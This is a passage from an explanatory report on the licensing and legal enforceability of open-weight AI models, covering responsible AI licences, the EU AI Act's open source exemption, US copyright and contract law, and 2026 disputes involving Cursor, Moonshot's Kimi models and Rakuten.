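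DeepSeek built R1 from V3. An outsider doing the same would have had to respect V3's restrictions, but a company can offer its own work on new terms at any time. The change in terms affected many people, since R1 had the most downloads of any model created in the year to August 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, did something similar with a dataset. It had designed a family of licences, called ImpACT, whose permissions depended on how risky Ai2 judged the material to be. The low-risk licence allowed people to make and distribute derivatives, the medium-risk licence restricted distribution, and the high-risk licence restricted derivatives as well. Even the *ImpACT License Low Risk* required anyone planning to release a derivative to tell Ai2 first what it was for, and allowed Ai2 to publish the answer. If Alder had used this licence for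 Heron, then before uploading Heron-Casual, Bo would have had to file a report that an OpenRAIL licence would not have required.

Ai2 released Dolma, the text collection on which it trained its OLMo language models, under an ImpACT licence in August 2023. Eight months later it switched to ODC-BY, a data licence that requires little more than credit to the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found uses for Dolma that Ai2 hadn't expected, such as predicting what data closed models were trained on, and that these called for a more flexible licence. Ai2 did not say that anyone had misused the dataset or that the restrictions had failed. It also let people who had already built on Dolma change the licences of their derivatives.

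McDuff and colleagues link the switch to the release of the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. A contributor to another thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, thought OLMo probably met the organisation's definition of open source AI, and cited Dolma's new licence.

Some developers have changed licence types more than once. Stable Diffusion was first released with use restrictions, then under an open source licence, and later under a responsible AI licence again. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open source licences, but asks people in accompanying guidance to obey the law and think carefully about high-risk uses. McDuff and colleagues conclude that developers care how people use their models, but hesitate to use clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

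### The argument over openness

The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source rules out use restrictions, and its supporters have resisted attempts to use the term more loosely. A contributor to the forum thread on R1 said that an earlier DeepSeek licence failed the definition because of its long list of restricted fields. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* summarises a webinar that the organisation held with McDuff, Contractor and others, where some argued that developers should call restricted models something else, such as "responsible source".

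*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a developer who objected to restrictions on practical grounds. Open source works, the developer argued, because nobody has to contact the owner before using a program. Even a clause as mild as "don't break the law" spoils this, because a careful user has to ask which law the owner means. If Cobalt sold its writing assistant in thirty countries, for instance, it would have to ask which countries' laws the clause covered, while Dana, who has never read the licence, would not ask anybody.

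Those who wrote the responsible AI licences reply that openness alone does not address careless or malicious use. They began their work after scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' personal data. They add that without the option of such a licence, a developer may not release a model at all. McDuff and colleagues stress that they want to offer developers a choice and do not think every licence should contain clauses that restrict use.

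Vague clauses mainly burden conscientious users, since a person who means harm is unlikely to consult a lawyer. But a model released with restrictions is more useful to the public than one that stays on the developer's servers. How much that benefit matters depends on how many developers would otherwise have withheld their models, and the interviews covered only four developers, too few to tell.

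A model released without use restrictions may still not qualify as "open source", because many developers don't disclose the details of their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with available training data accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 but only about 40% in 2025. DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions when it switched to the MIT licence, but it did not disclose the details of its training data.

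### Moving "do no harm" out of the licence

Public bodies have reached different conclusions about responsible AI licences. McDuff and colleagues note that PEReN, a French government digital regulation centre, prefers very open models whose licences still forbid unethical use. The Digital Public Goods Alliance rejected responsible AI licences. It keeps a list of recognised open software, data and AI systems that serve the United Nations' development goals, which governments can use to find tools they are free to adapt.

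The Alliance and UNICEF convened a group of practitioners to consider how the Alliance's standard should apply to AI. Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* set out the group's non-binding advice. According to Stinckwich and colleagues, the group recommended excluding responsible AI licences because they conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition and are so hard to enforce that they would not prevent harm. It moved the duty to "do no harm" to other parts of the standard. Developers would have to show that they had tested for problems such as bias and poor security, and supply a risk assessment, a guide to responsible use and a plan for designing the system safely.

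Under these rules Alder would have to remove the use restrictions from Heron's licence and do more work before applying for recognition. The tests might reveal that Heron is good at imitating local residents, but they would place no duty on Dana, and Alder would have no terms to cite against Bo or Cobalt. Stinckwich and colleagues similarly criticise the group for deciding whether to accept the licences without proposing another way to monitor harm after release or to divide responsibility among the people who adapt a model. In their view, developers can use licences to state what they expect of users, and licences should supplement other forms of oversight. But one of their interviewees warned that untested licences create a "false sense of security".

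The Digital Public Goods Alliance's own approach is largely untested. It updated its standard for AI in 2025, but had not yet recognised any AI systems when Stinckwich and colleagues published their report in 2026. They suspect that the requirement for open training data is a large part of the reason. The Alliance (2026) replied that it had deliberately made the standard strict and was reviewing how the rule on open data applies to AI.

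### The open source exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to think about their licence. It requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide documentation to firms that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers can avoid these three requirements by releasing the model under a free and open source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

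The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. If Alder trained Heron's 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, training took about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³, or 1.8 × 10²⁴, operations. That is well above the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a sign of a general-purpose model, but below the threshold for presuming systemic risk, so Alder could use the exemption if its licence qualified.

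The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give four examples of terms that forfeit the exemption:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use;
- a ban on passing on the model or its components;
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users;
- a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

A ResearchRAIL licence fails because of the first example. So does the licence of Qwen2.5-3B, which Alibaba limited to non-commercial use though it released several other sizes of the model under Apache 2.0. Llama 2's licence fails because of the third, since companies with more than 700 million monthly users need further permission from Meta.

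Behavioural-use clauses are harder to classify, because two statements in the guidelines are difficult to reconcile. The European Commission first states that a licence should allow use without any restrictions, apart from conditions on attribution and on distributing the model under the same or comparable terms. Taken alone, this would exclude every OpenRAIL licence. A few paragraphs later, however, the Commission permits "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular groups.

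The second statement is more specific, so a developer probably doesn't lose the exemption by including a carefully drafted list of restrictions. Alder's ban on tracking people without their consent protects a fundamental right and has a good chance of qualifying. BigScience's blanket ban on medical advice looks less proportionate. It is unclear from the guidelines whether one excessive clause would disqualify the whole licence.

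Asking people to identify themselves before a download can also put the exemption at risk. The Commission accepts reasonable security measures, including checks on users, if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country. But it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the developer needs the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. A developer who used the download form to build a marketing list would lose the exemption, whatever the licence's terms.

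The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break these rules. Alder could remove the doubt about its licence by choosing Apache 2.0, or it could keep its restrictions and write the documentation. The documentation would cost a large company little but might be a real burden for a small one.

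## Would a court enforce a responsible AI licence?

A developer who wants a court to enforce a responsible AI licence can sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract, but both claims face serious obstacles. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, conclude that most responsible-use terms would be hard to enforce in American courts. They knew of no developer that had sued anyone over such terms, so they reasoned from cases about software, databases and websites.

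Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying a work. If someone breaks a condition of the author's licence, the licence no longer permits them to copy the work, and further copying infringes copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied free software for model railways without the credits its licence required. A US appeals court held that the terms were conditions and that the author could enforce them through copyright.

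A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright applies to everyone. So if copyright protects Heron's weights, Alder can sue anyone in the chain who copies them without permission. If it doesn't, Alder has to show that the person agreed to a contract.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, mainly because US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office announced in 2023 that it would not register material a machine produces from a prompt alone. It compared a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist, who then decides how to paint. Training a model looks similar. Alder's engineers choose the data, the network design and the training method, and an automated process then sets each of the 30 billion weights. Sousa e Silva (2024), in *Are AI models' weights protected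 databases?*, also starts from the observation that nobody individually writes a model.

The rule on human authorship has held up so far. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in March 2026. This does not settle how the rule applies to model weights. The Supreme Court sets no precedent when it declines a case, and Thaler's application was for a picture that a machine had made with no creative contribution from a person, whereas a developer would say that its engineers contributed a great deal to the weights.

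Even if a court accepted the engineers as authors, it might refuse to protect the weights because they are functional. US copyright does not cover a procedure or method of operation, whatever form it takes, and a model's weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best argument for protecting the weights is that they resemble ordinary software, which is also a long string of numbers that no person typed. A programmer writes code in a readable language, and a program called a compiler translates it into the ones and zeros that a computer runs. American courts have protected the translated version since the 1980s. Someone who downloads Heron copies the whole file, just as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates something a person wrote, while the weights are not a translation of anything Alder's engineers wrote.

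A developer could also base a copyright claim on its choice of training data. Copyright can protect a collection if someone selected or arranged its contents with some creativity, and a little may be enough. According to a Penn Libraries guide, the court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* held that an editor who picked out a passage from a judgment had created a protected work, even if the passage was copied word for word. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the finding of infringement, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026).

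Suppose Alder's staff chose two thousand novels by hand to improve Heron's style. Alder might well own a right in that selection, but the right would extend to the weights only if Alder could show that the model is substantially similar to the collection, which is rarely true of a file of numbers. Most developers would not have even a right in the selection, because they start from an automated copy of much of the web, and taking everything available involves no creative choice.

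Developers who license their weights evidently believe they own them, but that belief does not change the law. In a mailing list post, Tilman quotes a footnote from a paper on copyright and generative AI, according to which such licences make sense only if there is something copyrightable to license. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, find no settled precedent and consider copyright protection unlikely. Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who reached similar conclusions about Canada and the EU.

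Copyright is more likely to cover the software that loads and runs the weights than the weights themselves. But many programs can run the same weights, so Bo and Cobalt do not need Alder's software.

### Conditions and promises

If a court decided that copyright protects Heron, Alder could enforce some of the licence's clauses through copyright, but perhaps not the ones it cares about most. American courts treat only some licence terms as conditions, which a licensor can enforce through copyright. They treat others as promises, or covenants, which a licensor can enforce only through contract law.

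In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The judges reasoned that without this requirement, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement. The case concerned a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. The game's terms prohibited automatic play, but the ban was not connected to any of those exclusive rights.

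Alder's flow-down clause would pass this test easily because it governs the distribution of copies and derivatives, much like the attribution requirement in *Jacobsen*. The ban on disinformation is more doubtful because it concerns what people do with text the model has generated. Describing the use restrictions as conditions, as BigCode did, may not be enough, since a court would look at what a clause regulates as well as what its drafters called it.

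### Do weights contain other people's works?

Alder's licence depends on whether Alder is the author of the model. Courts in London and Munich have recently ruled on weights and copyright, but they did not decide that question. Their cases concerned claims by a picture agency and a songwriters' organisation that models contained or infringed works they represented.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained the model outside Britain, so Getty argued that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this in November 2025. It accepted that an infringing article can be intangible, but held that the model's weights only reflect patterns from the training pictures and do not store the pictures themselves. Getty had not argued otherwise, as Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability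 AI* (2026) points out. Getty's appeal instead relies on how Stability made the model. Getty took that argument to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Days after the High Court's decision, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which represents German songwriters and music publishers, had complained that ChatGPT could reproduce songs by nine well-known writers almost word for word. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court found the lyrics were in the models' parameters and that this counted as reproduction, even if the models held them only as probabilities.

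OpenAI's case is under appeal, but the same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also loses some detail, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that they ordered Suno to stop storing six songs in its model and stop offering that model in Germany. The judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* appeared. Some copyright experts still deny that models store works, as Pinsent Masons notes.

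The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Getty never claimed that its pictures were inside the model. Neither ruling helps Alder much. If Heron contains no training works, a court still has to decide whether the weights are an original work of Alder's. If Heron does contain song lyrics, the songwriters own the rights in those lyrics.

There is one exception in theory. Alder could write its own text, train Heron to memorise it, and argue that anyone who copies Heron also copies the text. The Munich court's reasoning would support this argument. Henderson and Lemley consider the idea technically dubious, and they doubt that a large developer would try it, because the developer would be endorsing the argument that authors use against AI companies.

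The Munich rulings could matter more to Bo. The court treated offering the Suno model to the public as an infringement in itself. By the same reasoning, a songwriter whose lyrics Heron had memorised might be able to stop Bo from offering Heron-Casual in Germany, even with no agreement between them. The songwriter would then have a stronger claim against Bo than Alder does.

### A database right in Europe

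The EU, unlike the United States, gives database makers a separate right that does not require a human author's creativity. The EU's Database Directive of 1996 defines a database as a collection of independent works, data or other materials that are arranged systematically and can be accessed individually. For fifteen years, a maker who has invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents can stop others from taking or reusing a substantial part of them.

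Drazdauskas (2025), in *Artificial neural network as an object of legal relationships*, argues that trained weights can qualify because they are separable, individually accessible and valuable on their own. The claim about value is the hardest to accept. A computer can read a single weight from Heron's file, but the number 0.1 means nothing without the billions of other weights.

The investment requirement is another obstacle. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill*, a 2004 dispute over lists of runners in horse races, the EU's highest court held that money spent on finding and collecting existing data counts towards the investment, but money spent on creating data does not. Alder spends most of its money on training, which creates new weights.

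If a court nevertheless recognised the right, it would help Alder against Bo and Cobalt, because both take the whole file and the right, like copyright, applies even to people who have agreed to nothing. It would not help against Dana, who receives only text. The directive also reserves the right mainly for people and companies based in the EU, so most large American and Chinese developers could not rely on it. Getty brought a database claim against Stability but dropped it before the High Court ruled. That claim concerned Getty's own collection of pictures, so a ruling would probably have revealed little about weights.

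### Does a download create a contract?

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* says that if weights fit poorly into copyright and trade secret law, careful contracts are the last real protection. Whether downloading a model creates a contract depends largely on what the downloader sees and clicks.

American courts generally enforce "clickwrap" terms, which a user must actively accept, but not "browsewrap" terms, which a company only posts on its site. A notice near a sign-in button saying that users are subject to the terms falls somewhere in between. Meta and Stability AI require people to accept their terms before downloading models from their official pages. If Alder does the same, Bo probably has a contract with Alder. But people often upload copies of models elsewhere without the terms, and someone who downloads one of these copies has not accepted them.

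A separate acceptable use policy can be unenforceable even when the developer has published it on its own page. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that only 21.2% referred to such a policy in their documentation. Nearly a fifth of the 500 were Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' pages do not mention it, so a downloader may have no notice of it.

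Most of the Qwen models are also under Apache 2.0. That licence gives broad permission without limits on use and lists everything a person must do when passing the model on. Chae and colleagues conclude that it conflicts with any policy that withdraws some of that permission. They propose a rewritten Apache licence that includes the policy as an attachment and covers other rights as well as copyright. This would remove the conflict, but to enforce the policy a developer would still need either a right to license or a user who had agreed to the terms.

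Contracts are even less useful against people further down the chain. Bo's promise to Alder does not bind Cobalt. Courts have sometimes enforced restrictions attached to a particular object or copy of a program against whoever holds it next. But courts dislike such restrictions, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that they would apply them to weights that nobody owns. Open source licences avoid this problem by relying on copyright, because each new user needs the copyright holder's permission. Responsible AI licences use the same method, but it works only if copyright protects the weights.

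### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a contract that Bo has knowingly accepted may be unenforceable in part. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law can override it (pre-emption). The Copyright Act displaces any state-law right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as control over copying. Most courts therefore ask whether a contract claim involves an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

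Pre-emption can apply even to material that copyright does not protect, because Congress left that material free for everyone to use and a company could otherwise restrict its use by contract. A court that finds no copyright in Heron may therefore suspect that Alder is using the contract to create one.

Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on disc and resold the listings online, although the terms in the package banned commercial use. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, enforced the terms. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who agree to it, while copyright affects everyone, so contract rights are not equivalent to copyright. Many other courts have followed this decision. The decision is encouraging for Alder because copyright does not protect a plain list of telephone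 numbers either.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results, which the site's terms prohibited. Genius did not own the lyrics and could not sue for copyright infringement, so it sued for breach of contract. The judges held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control copying.

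In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California, William Alsup, applied a broader kind of pre-emption. Bright Data had collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms prohibited. The posts belonged to the users who wrote them. Alsup held that state law must give way when it obstructs the purposes of copyright law, and found three obstacles:

- X claimed a power to exclude others that its users had never given it.
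- Its terms would have prevented fair use, the copying that copyright law permits without the owner's consent.
- They would have restricted material such as user names, which copyright leaves free.

Judge Alsup was particularly worried that X had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, which he distinguished from a contract that two experienced companies had negotiated. A licence for an open-weight model is also a standard form that anyone in the world may have to accept. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, but if they adopt Alsup's approach, even responsible-use terms could become unenforceable.

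### Why a ban on disinformation may survive

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competition to be the hardest terms to enforce. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade people to use the model's output to improve other large language models. Meta probably did not own that output, so its position was much like that of Genius. Courts are also suspicious of agreements not to compete. Some such agreements break antitrust law, and California refuses to enforce them against employees. A developer would also look hypocritical if it defended training on other people's writing as fair use and then sued someone for training on its model's output.

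Responsible-use terms have a better chance because they are usually about something other than copying. A ban on impersonation protects people's names and privacy, and a ban on malware protects public safety. Henderson and Lemley imagine that a group uses ChatGPT for a disinformation campaign, the press blames OpenAI, and OpenAI sues the organisers for breach of contract. The group has copied text into and out of the chatbot, but OpenAI could argue that it is suing over the campaign's purpose and the harm to its own business, which copyright law does not address.

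The Ninth Circuit drew a similar distinction after surfers sued the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch for using a photograph of them in an advertising campaign. The court held that they could sue because the company had exploited their identities to sell clothes, which went well beyond republishing the photograph. Alsup likewise accepted that state privacy laws can apply alongside copyright law.

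The wording of each clause would still matter. A ban on infringing other people's copyright would probably fail, because it is about copying. Vague clauses would face more scrutiny than specific ones. Courts that follow *ProCD* would almost certainly uphold limits to non-commercial use, such as those in a ResearchRAIL, but the Second Circuit might not.

As a contract term, the flow-down clause is more vulnerable than the restrictions it passes on, because it regulates how people distribute copies and derivatives, as copyright law does. Henderson and Lemley place rules about copying, modifying and naming derivatives among the terms that stricter courts are likely to override. Alder could therefore find that its contract lets it enforce the ban on disinformation, which Bo has never broken, but not the duty to pass on that ban, which Bo has. Under copyright, by contrast, the flow-down clause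 would be easy to enforce and the ban on disinformation difficult.

### What Alder could win

If a court found a breach of contract, Alder would still have to prove a loss. Damages normally put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Alder gave Heron away, so it would have earned nothing more if Bo had obeyed the licence. The people Dana misled may have suffered, but Alder cannot collect damages on their behalf. In *X Corp.*, Alsup also found that the company could not show that it was injured by the copying of public posts it did not own.

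Alder would do better to ask for an injunction, a court order requiring Bo to remove Heron-Casual or add the missing restrictions. Copyright would help here too. In *Jacobsen*, the judges recognised that damages are hard to calculate for free software, and that the licence might mean little if the author could not obtain an injunction. A copyright owner who registered the work in time can also claim a sum set by statute without proving any loss. But the Copyright Office only registers works that have a human author.

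Henderson and Lemley also examine the other claims a developer might try, and find them weak:

- **Breaking digital locks.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Bo's fine-tuning weakened Heron's refusals, but the Copyright Office said in 2024 that getting around a model's safeguards in this way does not break the rule.
- **Hacking.** The Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who may lawfully use a computer system do not become hackers by using it for a forbidden purpose. Alder gave Bo the entire file.
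- **Damage to property.** California's courts allow a claim for interference with a computer only if it harms the computer or the owner's interest in it. Bo runs Heron on Bo's own machine.
- **Unfair competition and unjust enrichment.** Copyright law generally overrides these claims if they are based on copying.
- **Trade secrets.** Alder published the weights, so they are no longer secret.

Companies may still obey a licence to avoid a lawsuit, as Contractor and colleagues expected, even if they would probably win the case. Henderson and Lemley have seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms, and worry that such threats deter honest researchers more than criminals. Meta's ban on removing safeguards from Llama 3.2, for instance, has no general exemption for people who remove them to test the model.

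On the whole they are glad that the terms are weak. They would prefer legislatures and courts to prohibit harmful uses directly, because the public has some control over laws and none over a company's terms. But they admit that a private contract might restrict some hate speech and disinformation that the US Constitution prevents the government from banning.

### Heron under an MIT licence

Suppose Alder is an American company that releases Heron under the BigScience licence and requires people to accept the terms before they download it. Bo accepts them, makes Heron-Casual and uploads it under the MIT licence, without Alder's restrictions. Cobalt finds Heron-Casual and builds its writing assistant on it. Cobalt does not know of any restrictions on use, so its terms of service contain none. Dana then publishes the three hundred comments without disclosing that a machine wrote them, which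 Alder's licence forbids.

| Defendant | Alder's claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Bo | Copyright infringement | Probably fails because nobody owns the weights; otherwise strong |
| Bo | Breach of the flow-down clause | Could succeed in courts that follow *ProCD*; likely to fail in the Second Circuit; little or no money in either |
| Cobalt | Copyright infringement | Probably fails for the same reason as against Bo; otherwise strong |
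| Cobalt | Breach of contract | Fails, because Cobalt agreed to nothing with Alder |
| Cobalt | Interfering with Bo's contract | Fails, because Cobalt did not know about the contract |
| Dana | Copyright infringement | Fails, because Dana never copied the weights and Alder claims no rights in the output |
| Dana | Breach of contract | Almost certainly fails, because Dana accepted only Cobalt's terms |

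The result for Cobalt depends almost entirely on copyright. If Alder owned the weights, Bo's MIT licence would not protect Cobalt, because Bo cannot grant rights that belong to Alder. Cobalt would be infringing even though it acted in good faith, and Alder could ask a court to order it to stop. If nobody owns the weights, Cobalt does not need permission from Alder or Bo.

Alder could not enforce the licence against Dana in either case, even though the BigScience licence defines its users broadly. That could change if Dana had downloaded Heron from Alder's own page and clicked to accept the terms. Dana would then have made a promise directly to Alder and broken a clause about deception, which has a fair chance of surviving pre-emption. This would be Alder's best contract claim, and it would not depend on Bo or Cobalt, but Alder would still struggle to show that it had lost any money.

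Alder may also have a reason not to sue. Many developers collect their training data from websites whose terms forbid it. If Alder persuaded a court that online terms bind everyone who clicks on them, website owners could cite the ruling in claims against Alder. If Alder lost, the ruling could weaken every other model developer's terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that large AI companies may prefer to leave the question undecided for this reason.

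## Have breaches been detected, and have developers enforced their terms?

Developers have so far enforced their terms mostly by closing accounts. Henderson and Lemley reviewed the record in 2025 and found some account suspensions, but no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction. Closing an account would not stop someone who already has the model file.

Developers had many breaches to act on. The Stable Diffusion licences forbid harassment, and Henderson and Lemley read their terms as prohibiting sexual images of real people made without consent. People used versions of the model to make such images, and no developer sued them. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models in this way, but the case relied on a California statute about business practices, not on a licence.

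Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' inaction, because some of the developers are among the largest companies in the world and lawyers would probably take the worst cases for free. They think the developers' weak legal position matters more.

Several disputes over open-weight models became public in 2026. They were about credit and money rather than harmful uses, and the reports mention no lawsuit by a developer.

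### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model it advertised as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat, Cursor did not disclose in the announcement that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A developer who posts under the name Fynn found this out within hours by sending Cursor's network traffic through a program that records each request before passing it on. One request contained the model's internal name, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. The beginning plainly refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a kind of further training. Cursor had blocked this sort of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again, so the discovery depended on a temporary gap that Fynn called "probably an oversight".

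Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under the MIT licence with one added clause, which a commenter quoted in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. The clause requires any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Apart from the model's name, Moonshot used the same clause for Kimi K2 in 2025, and ScanCode LicenseDB has the full text of that licence under *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. Neither licence forbids any particular use.

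According to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then posted publicly that the team had tested Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, and found it identical to Kimi's. Du asked Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell why Cursor was not respecting the licence or paying fees. A second Moonshot employee confirmed the connection. Both employees soon deleted their posts.

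The question about fees is puzzling, because the public licence charges none. Du may have been thinking of a separate commercial agreement.

Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that Cursor should have disclosed the base model from the start. On 20 March, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

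It is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. Leaving Kimi out of the announcement was not a breach by itself, because the clause concerns the product's interface. Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation makes it likely, but not certain, that the product passed the revenue threshold. Moonshot was also free to offer Cursor or Fireworks different terms from the public licence, and it may have waived the duty to display the name as part of the partnership. Moonshot's statement does not give the partnership's terms or date. If the agreement came before the launch, Moonshot's head of pretraining apparently did not know about it. If it came afterwards, Moonshot forgave a possible breach within days.

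Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, was also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### Stricter terms for Kimi K3

Four months later Moonshot released the weights of a much larger model, Kimi K3, under a licence with stricter requirements for big companies. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls the licence a modified MIT licence and consistently describes the model as "open weight" rather than open source.

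The new licence, which Moonshot AI publishes with the weights, targets companies that sell access to language models. It calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving third parties access that lets them meaningfully control the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any twelve consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so Amazon would exceed it even if it earned nothing from K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

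The duty to display the model's name remains, with the same thresholds. But neither duty applies to purely internal use, or to companies that get K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified" hosting partner. The K2 licence had no such exemption. A product like Cursor's would probably not count as Model as a Service, because the model is built into an end-user tool. If its maker used a certified host, it would not have to display the name either. Moonshot has thus answered in the licence the question that the Cursor case left open.

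The clause gives Moonshot a basis for negotiating with cloud companies. China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026) cites an August 2026 Reuters report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on the three companies' clouds. The talks were at an early stage. iFeng's *中国AI新星谈判美国AI巨头，要分30%收入* (2026) reports that some smaller cloud platforms had already agreed to share revenue.

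One obstacle in the talks was measuring use. Large clouds sell AI models to businesses in bundles, with annual contracts and discounts, so it is hard to decide how much of a payment is for K3. TMTPost's *免费的代价* explains that Moonshot wants to verify how much K3 usage each cloud has sold, while the cloud has to protect its customers' data. A developer can struggle to see how its model is used on another company's servers, even when it knows which company that is and is negotiating with it.

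Renting a model can also bring restrictions that do not apply to the downloaded version. The data company Databricks forbids customers who use Kimi models on its service from building competing models with them or removing notices. Kimi K3's public licence does not ban building competing models. Databricks customers have accounts and contracts, so the company can enforce its terms by ending their service.

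### Rakuten's missing notice

The Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, in the same week as the Cursor dispute. The Japanese government supported the project, and Rakuten presented the model as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. Within hours, developers found "deepseek_v3" listed as the model type in the configuration file, which tells software how to load the weights. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) reports that Rakuten had removed the file containing DeepSeek's MIT licence and published the model under Apache 2.0. After the criticism, Rakuten added a notice acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright.

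Kocpc, a technology site, gives the same account and adds that the model's other settings, including its 671 billion weights, match those of DeepSeek V3. Rakuten (2026) lists the same number on the model's page. In the description there, it credits "the best from the open-source community" but does not name DeepSeek.

The MIT licence lets people change a model, sell it and put their own terms on their version, as long as they keep the original copyright notice. Rakuten was therefore free to choose Apache 2.0, but it should not have removed the notice. It corrected the mistake with a single text file because outsiders had embarrassed it. Neither report mentions any action by DeepSeek.

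A company can hide a model's origin without breaching a licence. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN released a model it described as "100% Saudi". Commenters noticed that it was exactly the same size as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and the person who had announced HUMAIN's model confirmed the connection. But MiniMax had built the model for HUMAIN on commission, as TMTPost explains, so HUMAIN had no licence to break by using it.

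### Recognising a model

The clues in these cases were names and settings, which are easy to check but easy to misread. Two models with matching designs have the same structure but may have different weights. Huxiu, for example, treats the Indian company Sarvam AI's use of the same methods as DeepSeek as a sign that it built on DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek has published those methods, and anyone can use them to train a new model from scratch.

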